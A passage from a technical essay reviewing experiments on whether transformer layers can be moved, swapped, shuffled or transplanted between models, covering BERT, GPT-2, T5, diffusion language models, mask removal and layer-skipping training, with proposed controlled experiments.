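| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization | Pre-norm | Post-norm | Moving three layers of BERT also moves six rescalings of the whole stream |
| Training task | Predict the next token | Recover hidden tokens | BERT's donor learns from far fewer predictions |
| Perplexity | Covers every token | Covers only hidden tokens | The scores measure different tasks, and BERT's are noisier |
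| Insertion method | Direct replacement and bridges | Possibly bridges only | Bridges raised GPT-2's perplexity by 32–38% |

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the masked-word task with the sentence "The early bird catches the worm", hiding "early" and "worm" and having the model predict both from the remaining words. To predict "early", BERT can use "bird catches the", while GPT-2 has only "The". BERT's perplexity near 3 and GPT-2's near 28 are therefore not evidence that BERT is the better language model, and subtracting one model's perplexity from the other's is meaningless.

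The number of predictions also differs. If Al-Zuraiqi hid 15% of the tokens, the usual share, the 100 test samples contain about 2,300 hidden tokens to predict, compared with about 15,500 predictions for GPT-2. During recovery fine-tuning, a block in an unfamiliar position would likewise have less than a sixth as many predictions to learn from for the same number of samples.

Xiong and colleagues found that post-norm models are also less stable at the start of training. Recovery fine-tuning of a pretrained BERT is less prone to this instability, but inserting a badly matched block could bring some of it back. One unstable run would be enough to explain the score at position 1.

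Al-Zuraiqi doesn't name the insertion method used for BERT, but attributes the failure to structures "incompatible with simple linear bridge alignment" and recommends better bridges for future work, which suggests that the BERT tests used bridges. If so, the relevant comparison is GPT-2's donor with bridges, which had a perplexity of 38.68 against LoRA's 38.51. Direct replacement lowered GPT-2's loss by 0.32 per token relative to bridges. BERT's donor trailed LoRA by 0.31, so an equally large improvement from direct replacement would have erased its disadvantage.

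### Swapping and shuffling BERT's layers

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by moving BERT's own layers without training a donor first. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The intact model was right 80.14% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

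Zhao and colleagues tried swapping all 66 possible pairs of layers. Swapping adjacent layers lowered accuracy by only 2% on average. Accuracy generally fell as the distance between the two layers grew, but the trend reversed at the longest distances. The model scored 62% when layers 1 and 11 were swapped, but 70% when layers 1 and 12, the first and the last, were swapped.

By contrast, GPT-2 and Pythia failed almost completely when Lad and colleagues swapped the models' first two layers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BERT's first and last layers are similar because both are close to the model's input or output. A model could also keep working after two dissimilar layers are swapped, because the skip connections carry the rest of the stream past them.

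To test larger changes, the researchers kept k randomly chosen layers in place and shuffled the others, making 100 models for each value of k. Median accuracy fell steadily as they shuffled more layers, but it reached chance only when they shuffled nine or more of the 12. Even then, many models scored well above chance.

They also fine-tuned the shuffled models for three more epochs, or fewer than 2,000 updates, compared with more than a million in BERT's original training. Some models with up to seven shuffled layers then matched or beat the intact one. This shows that the layers adapt quickly, but this result is weaker evidence of modularity than the scores before fine-tuning.

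When Zhao and colleagues filled all of BERT's 12 positions with copies of one layer, accuracy fell to chance. Three epochs of fine-tuning restored much of it, and the models built from layer 2, 3, 4 or 5 recovered best. BERT's layers therefore do different work from one another, as Llama 2's do, even though the order of BERT's layers matters little.

Accuracy at choosing among three labels is a much coarser measure than perplexity. Suppose the intact model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a swap lowers it to 0.5, with 0.25 for each wrong label. The answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69. Similarly, when Garcia deleted one layer from Qwen3-8B, the model's multiple-choice scores suffered far less than its ability to predict an exact word.

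The validation set also had only 983 examples, so a drop of two percentage points is about 20 answers. Measuring BERT's loss on hidden words after each swap, before any fine-tuning, would show how much damage the three-way test did not detect.

Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that bidirectional attention ties each layer to its position. BERT has bidirectional attention and post-norm, and its layers tolerated exchanges over long distances. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, BERT-Large also tolerated rearranged middle layers. *LayerShuffle* (2024) describes a way to train vision transformers, which also use bidirectional attention, so that their layers can run in any order.

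Zhao and colleagues moved layers that had learned to work inside BERT, whereas Al-Zuraiqi trained the donor alone before the move. That extra training, rather than the move itself, may have harmed BERT's donor.

### A bidirectional model that loses layers gracefully

More recent evidence comes from diffusion language models. Instead of writing from left to right, these models start with a text in which the tokens are hidden and fill them in over several passes, using attention in both directions. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026), the researchers deleted layers from three kinds of model:

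- LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch
- Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary decoder-only model
- Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and then had diffusion training

They chose the layers whose input and output vectors had the highest cosine similarity, and never removed two neighbours. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept, averaged over two sets of math problems and two of programming problems:

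| Layers removed | LLaDA (of 32) | Qwen2.5 (of 28) | Dream, base version (of 28) | Dream, instruction-tuned (of 28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 65% | 29% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 17% | 4% |

The difference in the number of layers explains little of the gap. Qwen2.5 kept about 16% of its accuracy without five of its 28 layers (18%), while LLaDA kept 92% without six of its 32 (19%).

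The bidirectional model depends less on its individual layers than the causal one, at least for deletion, which is the opposite of what the causal attention hypothesis would suggest. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Unlike Qwen2.5, LLaDA has a stretch of layers, roughly the first 13, where the residual stream's direction changes little from one layer to the next (similarities above 0.95), so deleting some of them has little effect.

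Dream was trained with diffusion, but its similarities closely follow Qwen2.5's, and it loses accuracy much sooner than LLaDA. The instruction-tuned version did no better than Qwen2.5. Bidirectional attention alone is evidently not enough to make a model robust or fragile, and the model's starting weights matter a great deal.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention mask. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training task, data and size, and LLaDA is the only diffusion model in the study that was not built from a causal model. LLaDA's robustness depends on which layers are removed. When Goel and colleagues removed six random layers, it kept 77% of its accuracy on grade-school math and only 36% on one programming test, compared with 94% and 83% when they removed the selected layers. They didn't report the same check for Qwen2.5.

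Nor does easy deletion show that LLaDA's early layers would work at another depth.

### Removing the mask from a trained model

Another way to study the causal mask is to remove it from a trained decoder without changing the weights. Each token can then attend to the whole text.

Removing the causal mask affects early tokens most. In a text of four tokens, the first normally attends only to itself, with a weight of 1. Without the mask, it attends to all four, and if its scores for them are equal, its weight on itself drops to 1/4. The last token could already attend to all four, so its attention doesn't change in the first layer. It changes in the second layer because the vectors of the earlier tokens have changed.

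In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) removed the causal mask as the first step in turning decoders into models that represent whole texts. They ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask and compared the two sets of vectors at every layer. In Llama-2-7B and Sheared-LLaMA, a 1.3-billion-parameter model derived from it, the cosine similarity was low at almost every layer and token. In Mistral-7B, it was very high throughout. The pattern held for other paragraphs and other versions of Mistral-7B.

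To see whether the vectors were still useful, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's final vectors. One task was to divide sentences into phrases, and another was to recognize names. The table shows the scores:

| Model | Task | With the mask | Mask removed | Mask removed, after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Phrases | 86.1 | 76.5 | 90.5 |
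| Llama-2-7B | Phrases | 88.2 | 78.2 | 91.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Phrases | 87.5 | 85.7 | 91.2 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Names | 96.1 | 92.2 | 96.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Names | 96.6 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Names | 96.5 | 97.1 | 97.2 |

The further training took only 1,000 steps, or 100 minutes on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers hid some of the tokens in Wikipedia text, which the models had probably seen before, and trained small LoRA matrices to predict them from the tokens on both sides. This short training was enough to repair the models, which suggests that most of what the layers had learned was still usable, though the training could also have changed what some layers do.

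The drop in the "Mask removed" column shows only that Llama's layers depend on the mask they were trained with. It isn't evidence that bidirectional attention disrupts layers in general. Llama was trained without access to later tokens, so its queries and keys may match those tokens in ways that training never corrected. BERT would probably get worse too if it were given a causal mask, because its layers were trained with information from both sides, but that wouldn't show that causal attention makes layers inseparable.

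Mistral-7B is consistent with this reading. BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that part of its training used bidirectional attention, for example over the first portion of each text. If so, its layers tolerate both masks because they were trained with both. The researchers cite no confirmation from Mistral's developers. On a set of 15 text-representation tasks, removing the mask raised Mistral's average score from 43.0 to 50.1 when the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens. The model therefore seems to use information from later tokens, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that removing the mask does little harm because later tokens have little effect.

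Studies disagree about how fully training can repair the mismatch. In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several decoders to represent texts, with and without the mask, and compared them on 30 datasets. For most models, the bidirectional version remained worse after this training, and Mistral-7B was again the exception. BehnamGhader and colleagues had found the opposite for Llama-2-7B, which scored 64.1 without the mask and 63.0 with it after similar training. Their bidirectional version first went through the 1,000 steps of adaptation, which may account for the difference.

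*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined what the adapted models had gained and lost. The test used five-word sentences and tried to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is a living thing, from the vector of another word. With the mask, Llama's vectors for words before the target were of little use, as expected, because the mask hides later words. The adapted bidirectional models did much better. For words after the target, the adapted Sheared-LLaMA got worse as the distance grew, while the original stayed fairly stable. Llama-2-7B declined in the same way, but less.

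Further training on whole sentences largely removed this weakness, so it isn't inherent to bidirectional attention either. Feng and colleagues examined only the final vectors, so they couldn't tell which layers had changed.

These experiments changed the conditions for all the layers at once without moving any of them, and most models failed until they had some training under the new conditions. Al-Zuraiqi's donors had a similar problem because they were trained on embeddings and then given vectors from other layers.

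### An experiment that varies only the mask

No published study seems to have trained two models that differ only in the attention mask and then compared how well their layers tolerate being moved. But suitable pairs of models exist. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) trained two models of the same design and size on the same data to recover hidden words, one with causal attention and one with bidirectional attention.

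Causal attention normally prevents a model from using the words after a hidden word to predict it. The researchers moved the hidden tokens to the end of the text, along with information about their original positions, so that a causal model can attend to all the visible words before it predicts a hidden one. The model can therefore use context from both sides of a word without letting all tokens attend to one another, whereas BERT does both.

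The causal and bidirectional models perform almost equally well. With 125 million parameters, the causal model recovered a hidden word 69.6% of the time and the bidirectional model 71.0%. With 355 million, the figures were 73.4% and 75.1%. The smaller pair has 12 layers and a stream of 768 numbers, like the smallest GPT-2 and BERT-base. An experimenter could delete, swap and replace layers in both models, with all weights frozen, and measure the KL divergence on the same hidden words.

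To separate the mask from normalization as well, the experiment needs four models, with each mask in both a pre-norm and a post-norm version. The possible causes then predict different results:

| If the cause is | These models should suffer most when layers move |
| --- | --- |
| Bidirectional attention | Both bidirectional models |
| Post-norm | Both post-norm models |
| The combination of the two | Only the bidirectional post-norm model, which is closest to BERT |
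| The masked-word task | All four, compared with models trained to predict the next token |

Each version would need several training runs from different random initial weights, because a difference between two single models could be due to chance. Researchers could then repeat Al-Zuraiqi's transplant, using the same insertion method at every depth and scoring the models before and after recovery fine-tuning.

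The last row requires models trained on next-token prediction, and these too can differ only in their attention mask. Ewer and colleagues train bidirectional models to predict the next token by giving them only the text so far and running the whole model again for each new token. Every token can attend to every other token in the input, which never includes the token being predicted. Perplexity therefore measures the same thing for these models as for GPT-2. However, the attention computation for a text of n tokens grows with n³ instead of n², so this part of the experiment would have to use small models or short texts.

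The main part would take relatively little computation. Artetxe and colleagues estimate that training one of their 125-million-parameter models took about a fiftieth as much computation as training their largest model, which has 6.7 billion.

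## Does cross-attention make layers harder to separate?

Al-Zuraiqi also tried the transplant method on T5-base, whose decoder has cross-attention, and it fell further behind LoRA than it had on BERT. Perplexity was 28.65 with the donor and 5.92 with LoRA, an extra loss of 1.58 per predicted token, compared with 0.31 for BERT. Al-Zuraiqi suggests that cross-attention creates dependencies between encoder and decoder that encoder layers can't learn when they train alone.

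The decoder depends on the encoder, but it is less clear whether this dependence is stronger than the one between early and late layers of GPT-2, or whether it caused the bad score.

### The decoder's second input

For one attention head in decoder layer l, cross-attention computes

Q_l = Norm(X_l) W_{Q,l}

K_l = H W_{K,l}

V_l = H W_{V,l}

output_l = softmax(Q_l K_lᵀ / √d_h) V_l W_{O,l}

X_l is the decoder's stream, with one row per output token, and H is the encoder's final output, with one row per input token. d_h is the number of entries in a key. Each decoder layer has its own four matrices, but all the layers use the same H.

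Each of T5-base's 12 decoder layers receives the encoder output H directly through cross-attention. If replacing a block of encoder layers changes H to H + Δ, the cross-attention keys in decoder layer l change by ΔW_{K,l} and the values by ΔW_{V,l}.

In a decoder-only model, though, changing a layer also affects every later one. Layer 5 of T5-base's encoder has 18 layers after it, six in the encoder and 12 in the decoder. Layer 5 of GPT-2-Medium also has 18, and the skip connections carry its contribution directly to all of them. GPT-2's counterpart to H is the keys and values computed from the prompt's tokens. When the model continues the prompt, each new token draws on them in every layer.

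The two kinds of attention are similar enough to share weights. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, merged them in an encoder–decoder model from Google by placing the encoder's output next to the decoder's own stream:

K = [X; H] W_K

V = [X; H] W_V

A single softmax then covers both sets of tokens. In a test with 2-billion-parameter stacks, this lowered the average benchmark score only from 47.8 to 47.5.

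A transplant can need only one repair even though 12 layers read H. Suppose a donor block preserves the encoder's information but expresses it in different coordinates, so that H becomes HR, where R is an invertible matrix. Applying the linear map R⁻¹ to the encoder's output restores the input to all 12 layers, because (HR)R⁻¹W_{K,l} = HW_{K,l}.

T5's decoder layers can't write to the encoder output H, so all 12 of them read any error in H that the encoder layers above the transplant haven't corrected. In GPT-2-Medium, by contrast, layer 6 can partly cancel a bad contribution from layer 5, and every later layer then reads the corrected stream.

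Cross-attention may make a decoder layer easier to move within its own stack. If decoder layers 4 and 5 swap places, each still computes the same cross-attention keys and values, because the encoder output H hasn't changed and the matrices move with the layer. Only the cross-attention queries change. In GPT-2, the same swap changes the queries, keys and values. Swapping neighbouring layers in T5's decoder and in its encoder, with all weights frozen, could show whether this difference matters.

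### Running the decoder on an unfinished encoder

In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) tested how well a trained decoder works with an altered encoder. Without further training, they stopped the encoder after some of its layers, applied its final normalization, and gave the result to the unchanged decoder. This altered the keys and values in every decoder layer at once.

One experiment tested whether three sizes of Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, could name the capital cities of 193 countries. When the country names were capitalized, all three models did better with the output of a middle encoder layer than with the top layer's. With lowercase names, the top layer was best.

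Performance didn't improve steadily with depth. Given a question about Colombia, one model produced the correct answer, Bogotá, after 12 of its 24 encoder layers. After 16 layers its output was that Colombians are a very friendly people, and after 19 it was Buenos Aires.

In other models, the decoder could not use the output of the early layers. Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model with 24 encoder layers, usually produced no text when its decoder read from one of the first seven. In one example, it transcribed a sentence almost correctly from layer 15 onward. In a translation model with 12 encoder layers, translations between English and French, Italian or Dutch improved rapidly about halfway up the encoder, but translations into Xhosa or Zulu showed no such jump.

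Fluent output alone doesn't show that a decoder can use the vectors it receives. In a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained to solve logic formulas, the decoder gave correctly formatted answers even when its input was random noise. The correct capitals and transcriptions are better evidence, since the decoder could get the question or the recording only through cross-attention.

This experiment is a mild test of separability because it removes the upper encoder layers rather than transplanting new ones. Still, if cross-attention made the decoder depend heavily on the exact output of the last encoder layer, removing half the encoder should have ruined the answers.

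### Other explanations for the T5 result

Al-Zuraiqi describes the T5 experiment in one paragraph but doesn't give the training task, the insertion position or the number of layers. The explanation refers to "isolated encoder training", so the donor presumably came from the encoder.

If Al-Zuraiqi trained this donor like the others, between a frozen embedding and an output head, its training target was unsuitable. T5's output head takes only the decoder's final vectors. The donor would have learned to produce vectors for predicting tokens directly, but in T5 its output goes to more encoder layers and then to cross-attention. The problem is milder for a GPT-2 donor, because GPT-2's output head receives the residual stream that the donor writes to.

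Al-Zuraiqi is therefore probably right that the isolated block couldn't learn what the decoder uses. But this is a limitation of the training setup, and it doesn't show that T5's layers are inseparable. Training the donor block differently could test whether they are. It could be trained inside T5 with every other layer frozen, so that its training signal comes through the real decoder, or trained to reproduce the original block's output, as in *Puzzle*. If either method produced a block that worked after insertion, cross-attention would not be the obstacle.

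T5's position information may have caused a separate problem. Attention alone ignores word order. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, T5 indicates order by adding a number to each attention score, depending on how far apart the two tokens are. Each head has 32 such numbers, with a single one for all distances beyond 128 tokens. With 12 heads per layer, T5-base's encoder has 384 of these numbers in total, and all its layers share them.

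Copying three middle layers could easily leave this table behind, depending on where the software stores it and whether the program passes it to the copied layers. Without the table, a bidirectional block would give each word in "dog bites man" the same vector as in "man bites dog". A causal block would keep some information about order, because the first token can attend to one token, the second to two, and so on.

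The donor would then have trained without information about word order. After insertion, the recipient's table would change the donor's attention scores in a way that was absent from its training. LoRA would avoid this problem because it leaves the layers in place. Al-Zuraiqi doesn't mention the table, but it is easy to test whether the isolated block lacks position information. If it does, shuffling the input words will only shuffle the block's output vectors in the same way.

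### Which parts of the decoder matter

Even in an intact model, some decoder layers depend on cross-attention more than others. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, measured this in translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers. They treated each attention step and each feed-forward network as a separate component, 30 in total, and gave each one two scores.

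**Contribution** measures how far a model's BLEU score falls when a component's output is replaced with zeros. BLEU rates overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Wang and Tu cap each drop at 10% of the intact model's BLEU, then divide it by the largest capped drop for any component. Their English–German model scored 27.56, so the cap was about 2.76 points. If at least one component reached the cap, a component whose removal lowered BLEU by 1.38 points would have a contribution of 0.5.

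**Criticality** is a gradual version of layer rewinding. It mixes a component's initial weights θ⁰ with its final weights θᶠ:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

The score is the smallest α for which the model loses less than 0.5 BLEU. A component that works with 20% of its final weights and 80% of its initial ones would score 0.2.

The two measures mostly agreed. Upper cross-attention steps mattered more than lower ones, the decoder's self-attention mattered least, and its feed-forward networks mattered most. The pattern held for English–French, for three random seeds, and for deeper and wider models. It also held for a model trained with components randomly switched off, which should make the model less sensitive to deletion.

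In these models, a change in H reaches every decoder layer but affects the translation mainly through cross-attention in the upper layers. Much of the apparent coupling between the encoder and the lower decoder layers therefore has little effect on the translation.

Components that are unimportant individually can't always be removed together. Wang and Tu could remove three or four at once without a loss, but removing more did significant harm. They also identified seven unimportant components, all in the decoder, and trained a new model without them. It scored 27.60 BLEU on English–German, against 27.56 for the full model, and 40.40 against 40.75 on English–French. A model of the same size with a four-layer decoder scored slightly lower than the new model, at 27.31 and 40.12. Decoders for summarization have spare capacity too. In *Block Pruning For Faster Transformers*, Lagunas, Charlaix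 and colleagues (2021) reduced the decoder weights of BART, another encoder–decoder model, by a factor of 3.5, and its result on a standard summary score fell by about two points.

Removing cross-attention at regular intervals works less well. In the T5Gemma 2 tests, keeping it in only some decoder layers lowered the average score from 47.8 to 46.5. The paper describes this as one cross-attention step for every six layers, but the tested model probably kept it in every second layer. It saved 184 million parameters, half of the 368 million saved by merging the two kinds of attention, which removes all the cross-attention parameters. Wang and Tu's results suggest trying the upper half of the decoder instead.

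### Swapping encoders through a shared vocabulary

Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) tested separability more directly in *LegoNN* by exchanging whole encoders and decoders between trained models. They report that ordinary encoder–decoder models failed completely, even when the two models differed only in their random seed. This is expected if each training run produces its own coordinates for H. Cross-attention need not be the cause, because the layers that Parra copied between separately trained GPT-2-style models, which have no cross-attention, also needed the donor's own embeddings.

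LegoNN fixes the coordinates in advance. At each position, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary of word pieces or speech sounds. The decoder turns the distribution back into a vector by averaging its own embeddings of the vocabulary items, weighted by their probabilities:

h = P W_emb

P is the distribution and W_emb is the decoder's embedding table. A few extra layers process these vectors, and an ordinary decoder then receives their output through cross-attention. In a second version, the decoder receives only a list of the most probable items, without their probabilities.

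The fixed vocabulary helps only if training gives its entries the same meaning in every model. To ensure this, Dalmia and colleagues use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to train the encoder's distributions to spell out the correct output. The encoder can repeat a symbol or output a blank ("-"), so "cc-at" and "c-aat" both count as "cat". The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that reduce to the correct text.

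An English–German experiment shows how much this loss matters:

| Training | BLEU with the model's own encoder | BLEU with another model's encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the CTC loss | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| Without the CTC loss | 29.2 | 0.0 |

The versions with and without the CTC loss both output distributions over the same number of entries, and both decoders use cross-attention. Without the loss, entry 500 can mean one thing in the first model and something else in the second. Once the entries have the same meaning for the encoder and decoder, the decoder works with an encoder it has never trained with, which is the clearest evidence that cross-attention itself does not prevent separation.

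The modules also worked across tasks without fine-tuning. Combining a Romanian–English encoder with the decoder from a German–English translation model gave 35.0 BLEU, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary Romanian–English model and 30.7 for the Romanian–English encoder alone. The transplanted decoder therefore added 4.3 BLEU, though it had the advantage of training on 7.4 million sentence pairs, while the ordinary model had only 610,000.

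In English speech recognition, the same type of decoder matched an ordinary model's error rate of 18.4%. The speech encoder alone had an error rate of 19.5%, so the decoder added little here.

Modularity slightly lowered translation quality. Averaged over several English–German test sets, the better LegoNN version scored 27.5 BLEU and the ordinary model 28.3. On a standard speech recognition test, modularity made practically no difference. However, the interchangeable parts are whole encoders and decoders, and the experiments don't show whether the layers inside them have become easier to move.

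### Building encoder–decoder models from existing ones

Another way to test the connection is to assemble a model from parts that have never used cross-attention. Rothe, Narayan and Severyn (2019) built models this way from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) in *Leveraging Pre-trained Checkpoints for Sequence Generation Tasks*. When they used BERT for both the encoder and the decoder, 195 million of the model's 221 million parameters came from BERT. The other 26 million, all in cross-attention, started with random values.

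The researchers then trained all the weights on each task. The table shows some of the results, and higher is better in every column. The fusion task is to merge several sentences into one.

| Encoder | Decoder | Fusion | Fusion, 1% of the data | German–English translation | One-sentence news summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Random | 86.9 | 69.3 | 29.1 | 24.24 |
| BERT | Random | 89.3 | 80.3 | 32.7 | 30.80 |
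| Random | BERT | 87.6 | 72.8 | 30.4 | 25.65 |
| BERT | BERT | 89.3 | 81.2 | 32.7 | 30.05 |
| BERT | GPT-2 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 31.4 | 21.91 |
| RoBERTa | GPT-2 | 89.9 | 80.3 | – | 15.88 |

A pretrained encoder helped greatly, even when the decoder and cross-attention were trained from scratch. With a BERT encoder, also initializing the decoder from BERT gave almost no further improvement, except when data was scarce.

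Combining BERT with a GPT-2 decoder sometimes gave worse results than random weights, although GPT-2 seems the natural choice for a decoder. Rothe and colleagues suggest that the two models' different vocabularies are the cause. RoBERTa and GPT-2 share a vocabulary, and together they had the best sentence-fusion score in the table but the worst score on news summaries, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

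In one experiment, the researchers used ten of BERT-Large's 24 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. The first ten layers gave a fusion score of 88.2, and the best subset found by a search (layers 9, 10, 13–18, 23 and 24) gave 89.1. BERT's embeddings alone gave 87.1. The layers evidently remained useful after losing many of their neighbours and gaining cross-attention. But the search used the evaluation set, which may have inflated the best score slightly.

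All these models also had a lot of training after assembly. Training for sentence fusion ran for 300,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 17 passes through 4.5 million examples. That was long enough for the layers to take on new functions.

In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) built larger models, released as T5Gemma, from Google's decoder-only Gemma 2. They used one copy of Gemma 2 as the encoder, with the causal mask removed, and another as the decoder. When the encoder and decoder were the same size, the researchers also copied each decoder layer's self-attention weights into its new cross-attention step, so no part started with random weights.

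These models matched the original Gemma after tens of billions of tokens of further training, which ran for up to 2 trillion. At the end of that training, the version with two 2-billion-parameter stacks scored 49.7 on average, compared with 47.9 for the original. The same design trained from scratch on 8 trillion tokens scored only 47.1.

The researchers also joined a 9-billion-parameter encoder to a 2-billion-parameter decoder. An ordinary transplant between these models would be impossible because the encoder's vectors have 3,584 numbers and the decoder's have 2,304. Cross-attention can connect them because each decoder layer's key and value matrices convert the encoder's output to a size that the decoder's attention heads can use, in effect acting as a built-in stitch.

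These cross-attention weights had to start from random values. The researchers trained only these weights for 1,000 steps, then trained the whole model. In a preliminary test on two benchmarks, the average score was 62.5 with this first stage, 61.8 without it, and 60.2 when it was extended to 5,000 steps. The combined model improved more slowly than the equal-sized pairs, but it soon passed the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and finished with an average score of 55.0.

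The most informative measurement would be the score after those first 1,000 steps, before either stack had changed. A good score would show that a decoder-only model's layers can work with a separate encoder once the connection between them is trained.

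## Can models be trained so that their layers are interchangeable?

Ordinary training always runs the whole stack in the same order and measures only the final prediction. Layer 7 receives only layer 6's output, so it can come to depend on every detail of that output without raising the loss. If layers are hard to move, the cause may be this procedure rather than the architecture. Several groups have changed the training while keeping the layers' design essentially the same.

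### Running the layers in random order

*LayerShuffle* starts with a vision transformer from Google, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as BERT processes tokens. The model has 12 layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers trained it further, for up to 20 passes through the images, repeating these steps for each batch:

1. Draw a random order for the 12 layers.
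2. Run the images through the layers in that order, then through the usual output layer.
3. Compute the loss and send the training signal back through the layers in reverse.
4. Update the weights.

Twelve layers can run in about 479 million orders, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them, so nearly every order in the test is new to the model. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs:

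| Model | Normal order | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.1% |
| Trained in random order | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| Trained in random order, with each layer's position as an extra input | 75.3% | 63.6% |

The ordinary model drops to the level of guessing, while the shuffled one keeps most of its accuracy. In the normal order, the shuffled model is 7.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. Some of this loss might be avoidable, since the researchers started from a model already trained in a fixed order and did not try training in random order from the beginning.

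In another version, a small classifier identified each layer's current position from its output with 99.99% accuracy. The researchers also plotted one layer's outputs, which fell in different regions depending on the layer's position. They conclude that layers adapt to where they are. But these outputs include everything that earlier layers added to the stream, so they would differ by position even if the layer always did the same thing. Plotting only the layer's own contribution would be a better test. It is unclear whether a shuffled layer keeps one function everywhere or switches between several.

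### Combining layers from twelve models

The researchers also tested these layers in other models. They trained 12 shuffled models from the same pretrained one and built 100 combinations, each with one layer from each model. The combinations averaged 59.7% in random order, only three points below the source models, even though their layers had never trained together.

All 12 models started from the same weights and trained on the same images, so they probably also shared the coordinates of the residual stream. The experiment doesn't show that shuffled layers would work in a model trained from different random weights.

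Combinations of ordinary models averaged 1.9%, even with every layer in its normal place. This is surprising, because those models had only one extra pass of training after they diverged from a shared starting model, and swapping several layers at once between fine-tuned versions of Llama did little harm. The extra pass may have moved the weights unusually far, or replacing all of a layer's neighbours may disrupt the layer much more than replacing a few. Either way, 1.9% probably understates how well ordinary models with a shared starting point combine.

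### Skipping layers at random

An older technique keeps the layers in a fixed order but randomly skips some of them during training. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) gave each layer a 20% chance of being skipped on any training pass.

Their 16-layer language model reached a perplexity of 18.3 on Wikipedia text, slightly better than the 18.7 of the same design trained without skipping. When they removed every other layer, with no further training, the remaining eight layers had a perplexity of 20.78 on the validation text. Models trained without skipping did badly after the same removal. When each layer is skipped 20% of the time, only about 0.7% of training passes use eight layers or fewer, so the model tolerated losing many more layers than it usually did in training.

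The method also works with bidirectional attention. Fan and colleagues cut a 12-layer RoBERTa to six layers and fine-tuned it on MNLI, where it scored 82.9%, against 82.3% for a RoBERTa trained with six layers from the start. In their language model, however, removing consecutive layers was still harmful, and the first and last layers still mattered most.

Developers of large language models later largely abandoned dropout of every kind. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, argue for bringing layer skipping back, based on more than 2,400 training runs. In the schedule they recommend, the probability of skipping layer l at training step t is

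p = p_max × l/(L − 1) × (1 − t/(T − 1)),

where L is the number of layers, T is the number of steps, and both counts start at 0. The bottom layer always runs, the top layer is the most likely to be absent, and skipping fades to nothing by the end of training. When a layer does run, the program divides its contribution by 1 − p. At p = 0.2, for example, the contribution is 1.25 times as large in 80% of cases, which keeps the average the same.

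| Model | Loss with all layers | Loss without every other layer | Training compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 billion parameters, ordinary | 1.849 | 4.260 | – |
| 1.8 billion, with skipping | 1.836 | 2.282 | 15% |
| 3.9 billion, ordinary | 1.732 | 6.446 | – |
| 3.9 billion, with skipping | 1.745 | 2.129 | 20% |

Removing half the layers multiplied the perplexity of the ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model by about 110, but raised that of the model trained with skipping by only 47%. Training with skipping had little effect on perplexity when all layers were in place, making it 1.3% worse in the larger model and 1.3% better in the smaller one.

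However, this tolerance is limited to the kind of disturbance used in training. When Elhoushi and colleagues applied skipping to only every second layer during training, the models coped best with gaps in the middle of the stack, but the training didn't help when the top layers were missing. *LayerShuffle* also trained a vision transformer with random skipping. The model tolerated missing layers but failed when its layers ran in random order, however many were kept, so a layer that works without its neighbours can still depend on its position.

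Neither study of language models put the layers into a different model.

### Training blocks inside a frozen scaffold

Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Training*, went further by training the two halves of a language model separately. The finished model has 12 layers and 1.3 billion parameters and follows the design of Google's Gemma. Their method adapts *Deep Incubation* (2022), which trained the parts of a large model separately by linking each part to a shared small model.

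The small model here, called the aligner, has four layers of the same width as the target's. The procedure is:

1. Train the aligner on ordinary next-token prediction, then freeze it.
2. Put the target's lower six layers in place of the aligner's lower two, and train only those six.
3. In a separate run, put the target's upper six layers in place of the aligner's upper two, and train only those six.
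4. Discard the aligner's four layers and join the two blocks, keeping the aligner's embeddings and output head.

The lower block learns to produce vectors that the aligner's upper half can use, and the upper block learns to use vectors from the aligner's lower half. The aligner thus sets the format of the vectors that will pass between the two blocks, even though the blocks don't train together.

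The table compares the results with those of a model trained in the usual way. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations, and both costs include training the aligner:

| Model | Perplexity | Compute | Training tokens (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 layers trained together | 15.0 | 268.4 | 33.6 |
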